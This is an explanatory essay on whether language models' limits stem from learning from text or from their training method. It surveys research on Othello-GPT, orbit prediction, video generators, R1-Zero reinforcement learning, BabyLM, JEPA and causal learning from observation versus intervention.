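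The choice of training games also affects what a model learns. Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on about 112,000 championship games, and its first choice was illegal 5.17% of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes an earlier study in which a version trained on championship games sometimes accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made it produce mostly invalid games. The version trained on random games did not have this problem. Experts avoid most legal positions, so a network trained on their games can rely on patterns that would fail in random play. But the championship collection was also much smaller, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

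In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what such networks carry over to new tasks. They trained several types of network on random games, then briefly trained them further to report the whole board. One type often got squares wrong, but its wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. It had apparently kept enough of the board to choose moves and lost some of the rest, as Spiegel would expect. Still, learning to predict moves also helped with another task. After being trained to judge which player had more discs, a network that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one of the same design that had not.

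### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment was about planets. Johannes Kepler discovered in the early seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also covers falling apples and tides. It says that the force between two bodies is

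F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that learns to predict orbits gets only as far as Kepler or all the way to Newton.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. Its predictions at the other points were poor. In a larger test on thousands of solar systems, they used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's force predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which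 does not include distance. When the program was given the predictions of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law every time.

A planet's orbit gives almost no information about its mass, because a light planet and a heavy one follow nearly the same path around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two correct forces from every test orbit in the training data, so that the network mainly had to work out how force changes with distance. They also repeated the work with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the formula was wrong again.

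In a smaller test, three language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each received 450 positions of a planet, with the correct force for ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. All three models can state Newton's law, but the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. The test is therefore weak evidence about their grasp of physics, though it suggests that they did not apply a law they knew when the prompt did not mention it.

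The orbit network was trained only on exact positions, the kind of direct measurement that text is supposed to lack. It learned to predict without learning the law behind its predictions. Because it was never trained on text, text can't explain the failure in this case.

### Changing the training changes the physics

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on how the network was trained. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. The tokens started as unrelated random vectors, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, with an R² of 0.86, and a network that represents distances badly can hardly discover a law about distance.

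Liu and colleagues therefore gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training solved this by teaching the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs. The network then predicted orbits better than the versions with tokens, but it did not learn Newton's law properly until the researchers also limited how far back it could look.

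Two past positions are enough to predict the next one by Newton's method. If the time between observations, Δt, is short, then

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt².

If gravity adds 10 metres per second to a falling stone's speed every second, the stone has fallen 5 metres after one second and 20 after two. The formula gives 2 × 20 − 5 + 10 = 45 metres after three, which is correct. The input already contains everything in the formula except the acceleration. A network given only two positions must therefore compute the acceleration to predict the next position. For a planet, this means computing the force of gravity.

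A network given a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, probes could read the force from the network given two positions almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999), but could read the shape of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). For the network given a hundred positions, R² was about 0.998 for the ellipse and 0.9 for the force. The same data thus produced something like Newton's physics in the first network and something like Kepler's in the second.

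This is strong evidence that the method affects what a network represents, but it doesn't show how to discover unknown laws. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew how Newton's equations work. Their simulations were also simpler, with the sun's mass always the same, and they probed the representations but didn't alter them to see whether the predictions changed. The network with a hundred positions predicted orbits more accurately. A developer who cared only about accuracy would have kept that network and its ellipses, so better prediction does not always lead towards the deeper explanation.

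### Video generators and physical laws

If text were the main obstacle, models trained on video should be much better at learning how objects move. In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues at ByteDance and several universities tested this with simulated videos of simple shapes that moved at constant speed, collided or flew through the air. They trained video generators of a common design on up to three million of these clips, then gave them the start of a new clip and measured how the shapes moved in the video they generated next.

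Within the range of speeds and sizes in the training videos, the generators were very accurate and improved with more data. Outside that range, their errors were roughly ten times as large, and neither more data nor a larger network helped much. In one experiment, a generator trained only on fast balls tended to speed up a slow one. When the training videos also included mirror images, with balls moving both left and right, the generator sometimes sent a slow ball backwards. It seemed to be copying the most similar training video instead of applying the rule that a ball keeps moving at the same speed.

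The generators also measured similarity oddly, giving more weight to colour than to size, speed or shape. After training on red balls and blue squares, a generator shown a red square turned it into a ball. However, the generators did better at combining familiar elements in new ways. When Kang and colleagues increased the number of scene types in another video training set from 6 to 60, the share of new videos that looked physically wrong fell from 67% to 10%. More varied training data can therefore hide the problem in most ordinary cases, and perhaps partly solve it.

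Commercial video generators have learned from a far wider range of material. Saman Motamed and colleagues filmed real events, such as objects falling or liquids being poured, and had several generators available in early 2025 continue the footage. OpenAI's Sora made the videos that were hardest to tell from real ones, but its physics was the least accurate. Newer generators have improved, so the scores are out of date, but the result still shows that a system can learn how the world looks much better than how it works, even when it learns from video. Critics often say something similar about language models, that they learn to write fluent sentences better than they learn how the world works.

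### The same picture from two kinds of search

A more direct way to study the learning method is to produce two networks that do exactly the same thing and compare their internal workings. Kumar and colleagues did this with networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the point's colour. Because the network's whole behaviour is one picture, researchers can draw every neuron's activity as a picture too.

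One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the program made slightly altered copies of the networks that had drawn them. Visitors had no fixed goal and chose whatever looked interesting. After many generations, one line of pictures led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues then took a network of the same design with new random connections and trained it in the usual way, by repeatedly adjusting the connections to reduce the difference between its picture and the skull. It learned to draw a skull that looked identical.

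The two networks were very different inside. The early layers of the bred network contained symmetrical patterns, which it used for both halves of the skull. The trained network's layers contained irregular patches, and the two sides matched only in the final picture. Changing a single connection in the bred network could open the mouth or close one eye while leaving the rest recognisable, whereas the same kind of change in the trained network usually just distorted the skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's arrangement *fractured and entangled*, because the network represents one idea in several separate pieces, and things that ought to be independent affect each other. They expect such a network to learn new things, such as a different face, less easily.

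The two searches differed in several ways, so it's unclear which difference caused the different results. In Picbreeder, people chose the pictures, the networks started small and grew, and there was no target picture. Kumar and colleagues cite an older experiment in which the same breeding program worked towards a fixed target picture without human help. It produced networks with more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that having a fixed target matters more than the program.

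Findings from a network that draws one skull may not apply to a language model. Representing symmetry doesn't help a network that has to draw only one picture, but it might help one that had to draw thousands of skulls. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this. They found that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had not connected addition in one context with addition in the other. GPT-4 could do both, but correct answers alone don't show whether it learned one general method of adding or just more separate ones.

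Their more recent example is from March 2025, when the image generator in GPT-4o could draw a man with an extra thumb on one hand but failed each time when asked for an ape with an extra thumb. There were only three attempts of each kind, and the next version may not fail this way. But a lack of visual data is not a plausible cause, since the system had learned from a huge number of images and could draw the extra thumb on a man.

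### Reinforcement learning on the same text model

The clearest example of a change in a large language model's learning method is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025. DeepSeek started with V3-Base, a model that had learned to predict text, and trained it further by reinforcement learning. It gave the model problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, for which a program could check the answer and its format, but no examples of good reasoning.

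For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers. If r is the score of one of them, its *advantage* is

A = (r − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the scores).

Suppose one of four answers is right and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes every token of the right answer more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers are wrong and score 0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

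DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for school students. Before reinforcement learning, the model (V3-Base) solved 15.6% of the problems at the first attempt, and afterwards it solved 71.0%. (The version of the paper in the journal *Nature* gives 77.9%.) When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, the score rose to 86.7%. During training the model began to write much longer solutions, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. It still read and wrote only text, so the improvement cannot have come from a new medium, and V3-Base's 15.6% was not the limit of what text can teach.

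DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to a smaller model, Qwen-32B, which then scored 47.0% on the same examination. Another copy of Qwen-32B learned by imitating solutions written by R1, a more polished successor of R1-Zero, and scored 72.6%. This second copy did no trial and error of its own, but learned to predict tokens in text written by a model that had. So token prediction can teach a good deal of reasoning if the text contains enough of it, and a model can gain some of the benefits of trial and error from text written by another model.

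### Did the training add ability or bring it out?

Some researchers think that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to do what it could already do. Yang Yue and colleagues argued for this view in April 2025, using a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt has a probability p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

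Reinforcement learning can make a model much more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a test has two problems, and before reinforcement learning a model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 5%. Afterwards, it solves the first in 95% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average score with one attempt at each problem has risen from 17.5% to 47.5%. But with 100 attempts at each, the old model would almost certainly solve both problems, and the new one would solve only the first.

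Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several models. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when each had one attempt, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve. Other results also suggest that much of the ability was present before reinforcement learning. Zichen Liu and colleagues reported that, before any reinforcement learning, V3-Base sometimes stopped to reconsider its work. Rulin Shao and colleagues found that one Qwen model improved by 21.4 percentage points on a mathematics test even when its answers were rewarded at random, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so they can only have strengthened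 something the model already did. They did not have the same effect on models from other families.

One good objection to Yue and colleagues' conclusion is that, with enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. Answers to the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have about a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. This objection weakens their result but doesn't overturn it, because they checked some of the rarest successes by hand and found valid reasoning in most of them. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where lucky guesses are much less likely.

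The other objection is that most reinforcement learning runs had been too short. In May 2025, researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems. It learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model had failed at every attempt. This is possible because succeeding at easier problems changes a model, which may then have some chance at harder ones. However, the starting model had already learned from R1's solutions, so the experiment does not show how far a model can get when it starts from ordinary text alone.

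The dispute also depends on what "ability" means. If it means correct performance on new cases, R1-Zero had gained a great deal. A model that finds a proof once in 200 attempts, and can't tell which attempt is correct, is of little use to someone who needs the proof. If "ability" means knowledge or methods, the evidence is divided on whether R1-Zero acquired any that V3-Base lacked. Either answer counts against blaming text for V3-Base's low score, because the ability came either from trial and error in text or from V3-Base's earlier training to predict text.

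### Learning from as little as a child hears

R1-Zero started from a model trained on trillions of tokens. The inefficiency claim is that a model can learn understanding from text, but only by using a wasteful amount of it. In BabyLM, an annual contest that researchers have run since 2023, entrants train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. The organisers estimate that most children have heard no more than 100 million words by their early teens. The texts include speech to children, conversations, stories and simple encyclopaedia articles.

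The winners of the first contest used improved versions of BERT, which learns by filling in missing words instead of predicting the next one. On the contest's tests, which mostly covered grammar and simple language understanding, they beat some models trained on trillions of words. The best entry in 2024 trained one network on both objectives. Many entrants had tried presenting easy sentences before hard ones, which seems closer to how children learn, but it mostly made little difference. So a better objective and network design can replace a large amount of text, at least for learning grammar.

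However, these models do not learn as efficiently as a child. Entrants could train a network on the same text many times, and some did so hundreds of times. In 2024 the organisers found that entries using more computation tended to score higher, and they later limited the number of repetitions. Grammar is also the part of language that depends least on knowledge of the world.

The 2024 contest had a separate category for models that also learned from images. The organisers supplied 50 million words of ordinary text and 50 million words of captions with their pictures. No entry in this category beat the organisers' own baseline models, which shows that adding pictures is not an easy way to make up for a lack of words. Pictures may still be useful, because there were few entries and researchers may not yet have found a good way to combine the two sources.

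Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues compared small models that learned word meanings with and without pictures. Pictures helped when the models had very little text, but the advantage mostly disappeared as the amount of text grew. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head and what people said nearby. The network could then pick which of four pictures matched a word 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. That task requires pictures, but they seem to help much less in learning how words relate to each other.

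In 2023, Ilya Sutskever expected good next-token prediction to lead to an understanding of reality. He later put more emphasis on learning efficiency, telling Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every known technique. Most people would expect a better career from a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours of practice.

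Sutskever thinks evolution can't fully explain why people learn so quickly. It may have prepared us to see and walk, but people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and these are too recent for evolution to have shaped us for them. He concludes that people probably have a better way of learning than models do. His examples are informal comparisons rather than measurements, and a student who starts programming already has two decades of general experience. Programming is still a useful example for separating the effects of medium and method, because it takes place almost entirely in text. If a model needs far more practice than a student to become a good programmer, a lack of images in its training is unlikely to be the main reason.

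### LeCun's alternative to predicting every detail

LeCun's criticism of language models combines a complaint about text with a complaint about how they learn. His proposal for a better method, from 2022, is the *joint embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. Suppose that a network sees the start of a video taken from a moving car and has to predict the next second. It may be able to predict where the road and the other cars will be, but not how every leaf on the trees will move. A network that must predict every pixel spends much of its effort on the leaves. In a JEPA, one part of the network, the encoder E, turns both the start of the video, x, and the continuation, y, into representations. Another part, the predictor P, tries to get from the first representation to the second. Training reduces

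‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²,

the squared distance between the predicted representation and the actual one. The encoder can therefore leave out the leaves if nothing in x helps to predict them.

The network can easily make perfect predictions without learning anything if its encoder gives every video the same representation. Developers have several ways to prevent this. In Meta's V-JEPA, for instance, a second encoder that changes more slowly produces the representation of y.

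In February 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta, including LeCun, tested V-JEPA with a method that psychologists use with infants. They showed it pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, such as a ball that disappears behind a screen and never comes back into view. They counted V-JEPA as correct if its predictions were less accurate for the impossible video. It was right in 98% of pairs on one standard test, while a network trained to predict pixels and language models that could also process video did little better than chance. The networks also differed in size and training data, and V-JEPA did much worse on two other tests. Still, the result is good evidence for LeCun's argument about the training objective, because V-JEPA and the pixel predictor both learned from video.

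LeCun's example of leaves, whose exact movements can't be predicted, explains why predicting video pixel by pixel works badly, but it is not evidence against learning from text. He accepts that predicting tokens works well for text. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, while nobody can list every possible next second of a video. People also leave out most of this unpredictable detail when they write.

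LeCun also argues that errors accumulate when a model produces text one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irreversibly off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, that is about 0.00004. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that the model can never recover from a mistake. R1-Zero learned to go back over its work and correct it, and its answers got better as they got longer. The argument would also apply equally to a model that produced video frame by frame.

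The remaining objection to text itself is that it leaves out most of what people learn by watching and handling things, a claim LeCun also supports with his estimates of how much data a child sees. A new training objective can't supply content that the training data lack, but it could help a model learn more from the text it has. In September 2025, Hai Huang, LeCun and Randall Balestriero tested this by adding a JEPA objective to the ordinary training of language models. They used pairs of texts with the same content, such as a request in English and the computer code that carries it out, and trained each model to predict the representation of one from the other while it continued to predict tokens. On several tasks, including writing code and solving word problems, these models did better than models trained only to predict tokens. The method needs two versions of the same content, which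 most text does not have.

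## Whether learning cause and effect requires acting

A network that learns to predict text, video or orbits has no influence on the data it receives. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, thinks this keeps such systems from reasoning about actions and experiments. His view leads to the strongest argument against language models that doesn't depend on text, since it applies equally to a network that watches video:

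1. A system trained to predict existing data only observes.
2. Observations alone generally do not settle what causes what.
3. Understanding the world requires knowing what causes what.
4. Therefore a system trained only to predict existing data cannot understand the world.

Pearl adds that changing the training objective will not help as long as the system makes "no reference to the world outside the data". Lampinen, Chan and colleagues quote this passage to dispute it in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023).

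### Observing, intervening and imagining alternatives

In 2012 Franz Messerli reported that countries where people eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79. Pearl distinguishes three kinds of question we could ask about this. The first, *observing*, is how often countries that eat a lot of chocolate have many laureates. The second, *intervening*, is how many countries would have many laureates if somebody made them all eat a lot of chocolate. The third, *imagining alternatives*, is whether Switzerland, which has plenty of both, would still have its laureates if it had eaten less.

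Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, use a simplified version in which wealth explains both. Suppose that 40 of 80 countries are rich. Each rich country has a one-half chance of eating a lot of chocolate and, independently, a one-half chance of having many laureates. Poor countries have neither. On average, we get:

| | Many laureates | Few laureates |
|---|---|---|
| A lot of chocolate | 10 | 10 |
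| Little chocolate | 10 | 50 |

Suppose instead that wealth is irrelevant and chocolate helps to produce laureates. Twenty countries eat a lot of chocolate, and half of them have many laureates. Of the other 60 countries, one in six has many. This gives the same table, so we could never learn which story is true by counting more countries.

An experiment would show whether wealth or chocolate is the cause. If somebody makes all 80 countries eat a lot of chocolate, the number with many laureates stays at 20 if wealth is the cause and rises to 40 if chocolate is. In Pearl's notation, "do" marks an intervention. P(many laureates | a lot of chocolate) is 1/2 in both cases, but P(many laureates | do(a lot of chocolate)) is 1/4 if wealth is the cause and 1/2 if chocolate is.

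Working out what would have happened under different conditions requires still more knowledge. If wealth is what gives countries many laureates, a country with a lot of chocolate and many laureates would certainly have had them without the chocolate. If chocolate is the cause, experiments show that a sixth of countries would have many laureates without it and half would with it, but not how far these groups overlap. The probability that this country would have had many laureates without the chocolate could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/3, even for someone who knows the result of every possible experiment on chocolate.

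Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved that observations are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions unless the learner also makes assumptions about how the data arose, a result called the *causal hierarchy theorem*. For example, a learner that also recorded each country's wealth could see that chocolate makes no difference among rich countries, but it would have to assume that no other hidden factor was at work. In some cases, a mathematical assumption about the random influences on two quantities is enough to show which one causes the other.

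### Text records other people's experiments

Premise 1 is true of the learner but not of its data. Suppose a newspaper reports that a school gave chocolate to pupils picked by lottery and found no effect on their marks. A reader learns the result of an intervention without having made one. Lampinen and colleagues point out that reading a scientific paper instead of writing it does not make its data observational. The internet also contains many accounts of informal experiments, such as a programmer changing one line at a time until the program worked.

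Video shows interventions too, such as a hand pressing a switch before a light comes on. But it seldom shows why the person pressed the switch at that moment, and whatever prompted the press might also have turned on the light. In a written report, researchers can state that they chose the moment at random. Text may therefore be the better medium for learning about causes.

Zečević and colleagues accept that a model can get around the theorem by learning from text, but deny that such a model understands causes. They count it as understanding if someone works out from measurements in many towns and mountain ranges that altitude affects temperature, but not if someone reads it on Wikipedia. They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only if its training text contained the fact and repeating it was the best way to reduce the training error.

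They admit that checking this against the training data would be extremely difficult, so they tested the models' answers instead. They asked questions such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C, with chains of up to ten letters. GPT-3 answered 45% correctly, and two other models 50% and 20%. GPT-4 answered every question correctly, but an earlier version of the paper was already online and might have been in its training data. On a separate task, naming the causal links in systems that researchers already understand, GPT-4 did about as badly as the others.

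One result from Zečević and colleagues seems to conflict with their conjecture. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about invented things such as "Quab" and "Wahrg". It could hardly have read what a Quab causes, so it probably combined the statements in the question. They could reply that this requires logic but no knowledge of causes. Even so, people can understand that smoking causes cancer after learning it secondhand. A more informative test would be to give a model a system that no text describes and see whether it can find out how the system works.

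### Learning to experiment by watching

Lampinen and colleagues trained networks without letting them act, which they compare to becoming a scientist by reading a textbook about earlier experiments. Their simulated system had five variables, A to E, and the links between them changed in every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn and measured the effect on the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. The networks learned only to predict the expert's actions from records of these episodes, much as a language model learns to predict tokens.

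In the training records, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act for itself in systems where D was the strongest influence on E. It ran the experiments, discovered the new link and used it, achieving close to the best possible results. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations. In a version with ten variables, only five of which mattered in each episode, it also learned to experiment on just those five, including in combinations it had never seen.

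They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only by next-token prediction. In a text game, one property of objects (colour, shape or texture) determined which object won a reward, and the player could change objects to find out which property it was. The prompt contained four examples, in which only two of the three properties ever determined the winner. Chinchilla could discover the third property through its own experiments, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Explanations also helped the networks that learned from pictures. When a winning object was unusual in colour, shape and texture at once, a network trained to predict explanations that mentioned shape later chose objects by shape.

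These experiments refute the claim that a system can learn to investigate causes only by investigating them. They do not show that it can discover new causal links without acting, because the networks still had to intervene during the test to find them. The training data were also unusually helpful, since an expert carried out a complete set of experiments in every episode. Internet text contains many flawed experiments and even more opinions. Lampinen and colleagues say that learning by acting can still be much more effective, partly because records of an expert's successes rarely show how to recover from a mistake.

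### What an agent that adapts must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned a model of cause and effect in its environment if it makes good decisions after a wide enough range of changes to that environment.

The proof works by reconstructing the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose we tell an agent that somebody has made every country eat a lot of chocolate, then offer it a bet that pays a dollar if a random country has many laureates. The bet is worth 25 cents if wealth is the cause and 50 cents if chocolate is. An agent that always decides well will pay 35 cents for the bet only if chocolate is the cause, so we can infer the cause from its decision. Richens and Everitt keep the rewards fixed and mix different interventions in different proportions. The mixtures at which the agent switches decisions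 reveal the causal links, even between things that the agent never observes.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent must cope with changes to any of the variables that affect its success, and the best decision must depend on the state of the environment.
- Its decisions must not affect that environment, as when a doctor estimates a patient's risk but does not treat the patient.
- The result covers almost all environments, with exceptions for a few in which effects happen to cancel out.

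An agent that always makes the best decision must have an exact causal model, but one that falls slightly short needs only an approximate model, which may leave out weak causal links. A later paper, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), is titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. "Mediation" here means that the agent's decisions affect the environment.

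The theorem applies to any agent, however it learned, including one that learned everything from text. But the training data must contain enough information to settle the causal structure. A learner that has only the table of 80 countries cannot work out how to adapt, whatever its training objective, while one whose training text describes the right experiments might. The theorem doesn't show that today's language models have causal models, because nobody has shown that any of them can adapt to such a wide range of changes.

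In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent whose environment stays the same but who is given many different goals, some of which require several steps. They prove that an agent that does well at these goals must have learned to predict what its actions will do.

Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. We offer an agent two ways to win over ten pulls, and its first move commits it to one of them. Either the door must open more than six times, or it must open six times or fewer. A good agent chooses "more than six", which has a probability of about 65%. If we raise the number to seven, it switches to "seven or fewer". From this switch we can tell that it expects the door to open about seven times in ten. If P is the true probability, n the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ how far its success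 rate may fall short of the best possible one, as a fraction of that rate, then the error in the probability we recover is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the lever, the limit is about 0.20 with 11 steps and 0.06 with 101 if the agent always does as well as possible. If the agent has only half the best possible success rate, the limit with 101 steps is still about 0.09. Long plans therefore require accurate predictions even from an agent that often fails.

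This proof assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Few real environments meet these conditions. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not have such a model. They show only that someone could recover the model from the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. The proof therefore doesn't establish the strong kind of world model, which must help to cause what the system does.

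The agents in the two results also need different knowledge. Suppose a switch makes a lamp shine and a shelf grow warm at the same time. An agent that knows this can use the switch to get light or warmth without knowing whether the lamp warms the shelf. That matters only if someone fits a lamp that gives off no heat. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

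### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

David Silver, then at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, think that relying on human data limits what AI can achieve. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that the best of this data will soon run out and that it cannot contain discoveries nobody has made. They want systems that learn continuously, over months or years, from the results of their own actions.

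They also want those results to determine the reward. A system scored by an expert who only reads its cake recipes can't learn to make a cake that the expert wrongly expects to be bad, but it can learn to if people eat the cake and say whether they liked it. Their main example of learning from experience is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people. It then produced a hundred million more by trial and error, using a program that checks proofs, and became the first system to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

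Silver and Sutton imagine an AI system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago. It might attribute a physical event to spirits in objects, while a system trained on thought from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these ways of thinking by testing them against the world. A system that could not test its ideas this way would become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

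This is a good argument that someone has to investigate the world for knowledge to grow, but it doesn't show that a learner must do so to understand what others have found. A student can understand Newton's mechanics just by reading about it. Some discoveries also require no intervention. Kepler worked out the shape of the planets' orbits from Tycho Brahe's records, without being able to alter the planets' motion.

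The argument also applies to images. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that Sutton objects to systems trained on human text and images because both are static. Silver said on a podcast in April 2025 that language models are powerful but limited by what people know. Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026) reports that he has since left DeepMind to start his own company.

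### Is interaction part of the medium or the method?

Comparing a language model with a child changes both the medium and the method, but the two can vary separately:

| | Only observes | Acts and sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A language model in pretraining | A model that writes code, runs it and reads the output |
| Images or video | A network that predicts video | A robot that learns with a camera |

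A model that changes one line of a program and runs it again makes an intervention in Pearl's sense, although everything it receives is text. A network trained on a million hours of video receives far more sensory detail but never intervenes. Interaction therefore depends on the learning method rather than the input medium. AlphaProof and R1-Zero both learned by trial and error without visual input. Ma and Narayanan think that understanding causes requires interaction, but they accept that it can take place in a purely digital environment.

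However, interaction also affects the content of the data. A learner that interacts produces data that would not otherwise exist, and it chooses which data to produce. A passive learner can get the same data from a record of someone else's experiments, but it cannot choose the next experiment. What a system learns also depends on what it can act on. Running programs, for example, teaches a model little about falling cups. But a model can send instructions as text to equipment that affects physical things. Silver and Sutton suggest that an AI system could operate a telescope or a laboratory's robotic arm, and the readings could come back as numbers in text.

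### Tests of models as experimenters

Several groups have recently tested whether language models can discover causes by experiment. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates a random causal system for each test, so a model cannot recall the answer and has to find both the causal links and the equations behind them. Models recovered the system more faithfully when they combined observation with intervention, and even strong models had difficulty with intervention alone. Models often stopped too early, and having them check their conclusions against the evidence helped.

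Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, gave models a limited number of interventions and scored the causal arrows they drew, penalizing both wrong and missing arrows. A standard statistical algorithm that could also choose interventions scored 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 31.7%, random arrows 23.6% and GPT-5.4 22.9%. The algorithm drew few arrows and was usually right, while the models drew too many. Deb and colleagues describe the results as a check on the benchmark itself, because random guessing does so well on it. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released newer models since then. For both reasons, the scores are weak evidence about what the best models can do.

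*Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) attributes 94.5% of the models' mistakes to how they designed their experiments and the rest to the conclusions they drew. Basic statistical tools helped models from several families considerably. Deb and colleagues, however, found that such tools often made models hold back from useful interventions.

If most of the mistakes are in experimental design, the models are weak in the part of science that published text records least. Papers report the experiments that researchers ran but seldom the ones they considered and rejected. Lampinen and colleagues' networks saw every step of the expert's procedure and learned to design experiments well, although the systems in that study were simple. The gap in the published record is a plausible explanation for the models' weakness, but it is untested, and the models may also have had too little practice at experimenting.

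A model that can act does not necessarily learn from the results. *ACED-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which language models behaved much the same when researchers shuffled their feedback, and did worse than older methods for choosing experiments. These tests measure how well models experiment after training, so they cannot show whether acting during training would have made the models better at experimenting. To test that, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on its own experiments and another on the written record of the same experiments.

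## What each position predicts about AI capabilities

If text itself limits understanding, models trained only on text should stop improving on spatial, physical and causal tasks whatever the training method, and adding images should raise their scores sharply. If the learning method matters more, new training methods should raise scores without a change of medium, and models trained on images or video with existing methods should keep the same weaknesses.

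Only some critics of text expect progress to stall. The ceiling claim predicts this, but the inefficiency claim predicts only slower or more expensive progress, so a text-only model that trails the leaders by a year would fit it well. The a priori version of the no-understanding claim is compatible with any test score.

Spiegel argues in The Gradient that adding images will not fix what is wrong with language models. A model can learn to reject "The fridge is in the apple" by picking up from text which nouns can go inside which, without knowing that fridges are bigger than apples. Developers usually train a separate network for each medium and then join them, so different parts of the system may represent the same thing differently. He expects such systems to fail at problems like untying a knot, and thinks they should learn by interacting with the world from the start.

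### Which strong models have learned only from text

Most of the leading models of late 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, have learned from images as well as text, so their successes do not directly test whether text alone can produce understanding. If GPT-6 solves a spatial puzzle, a critic can attribute its success to the images in its training data.

The best test cases are Chinese models. DeepSeek (2026) lists "Text" as the only modality of its V4 models, which it released in April as V4 Pro and the smaller V4 Flash. According to Z.ai's documentation, *GLM-5.3*, the company's flagship from the summer, accepts "text-only inputs".

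A model that accepts only text may still have seen images in training, and neither company explicitly rules this out. DeepSeek describes its training data only as public and licensed material. NVIDIA, a chip maker that distributes the model but did not develop it, lists the training data as text in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*. OpenAI did say that it trained gpt-oss, a pair of open models from August 2025, on a text-only dataset. These models are weaker than the newest ones but better documented.

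A text-only model's training data may also include picture descriptions written by a multimodal model. The text-only model still meets the definition because its own input is all text, but some of the information in those descriptions may come from the multimodal model's training on images.

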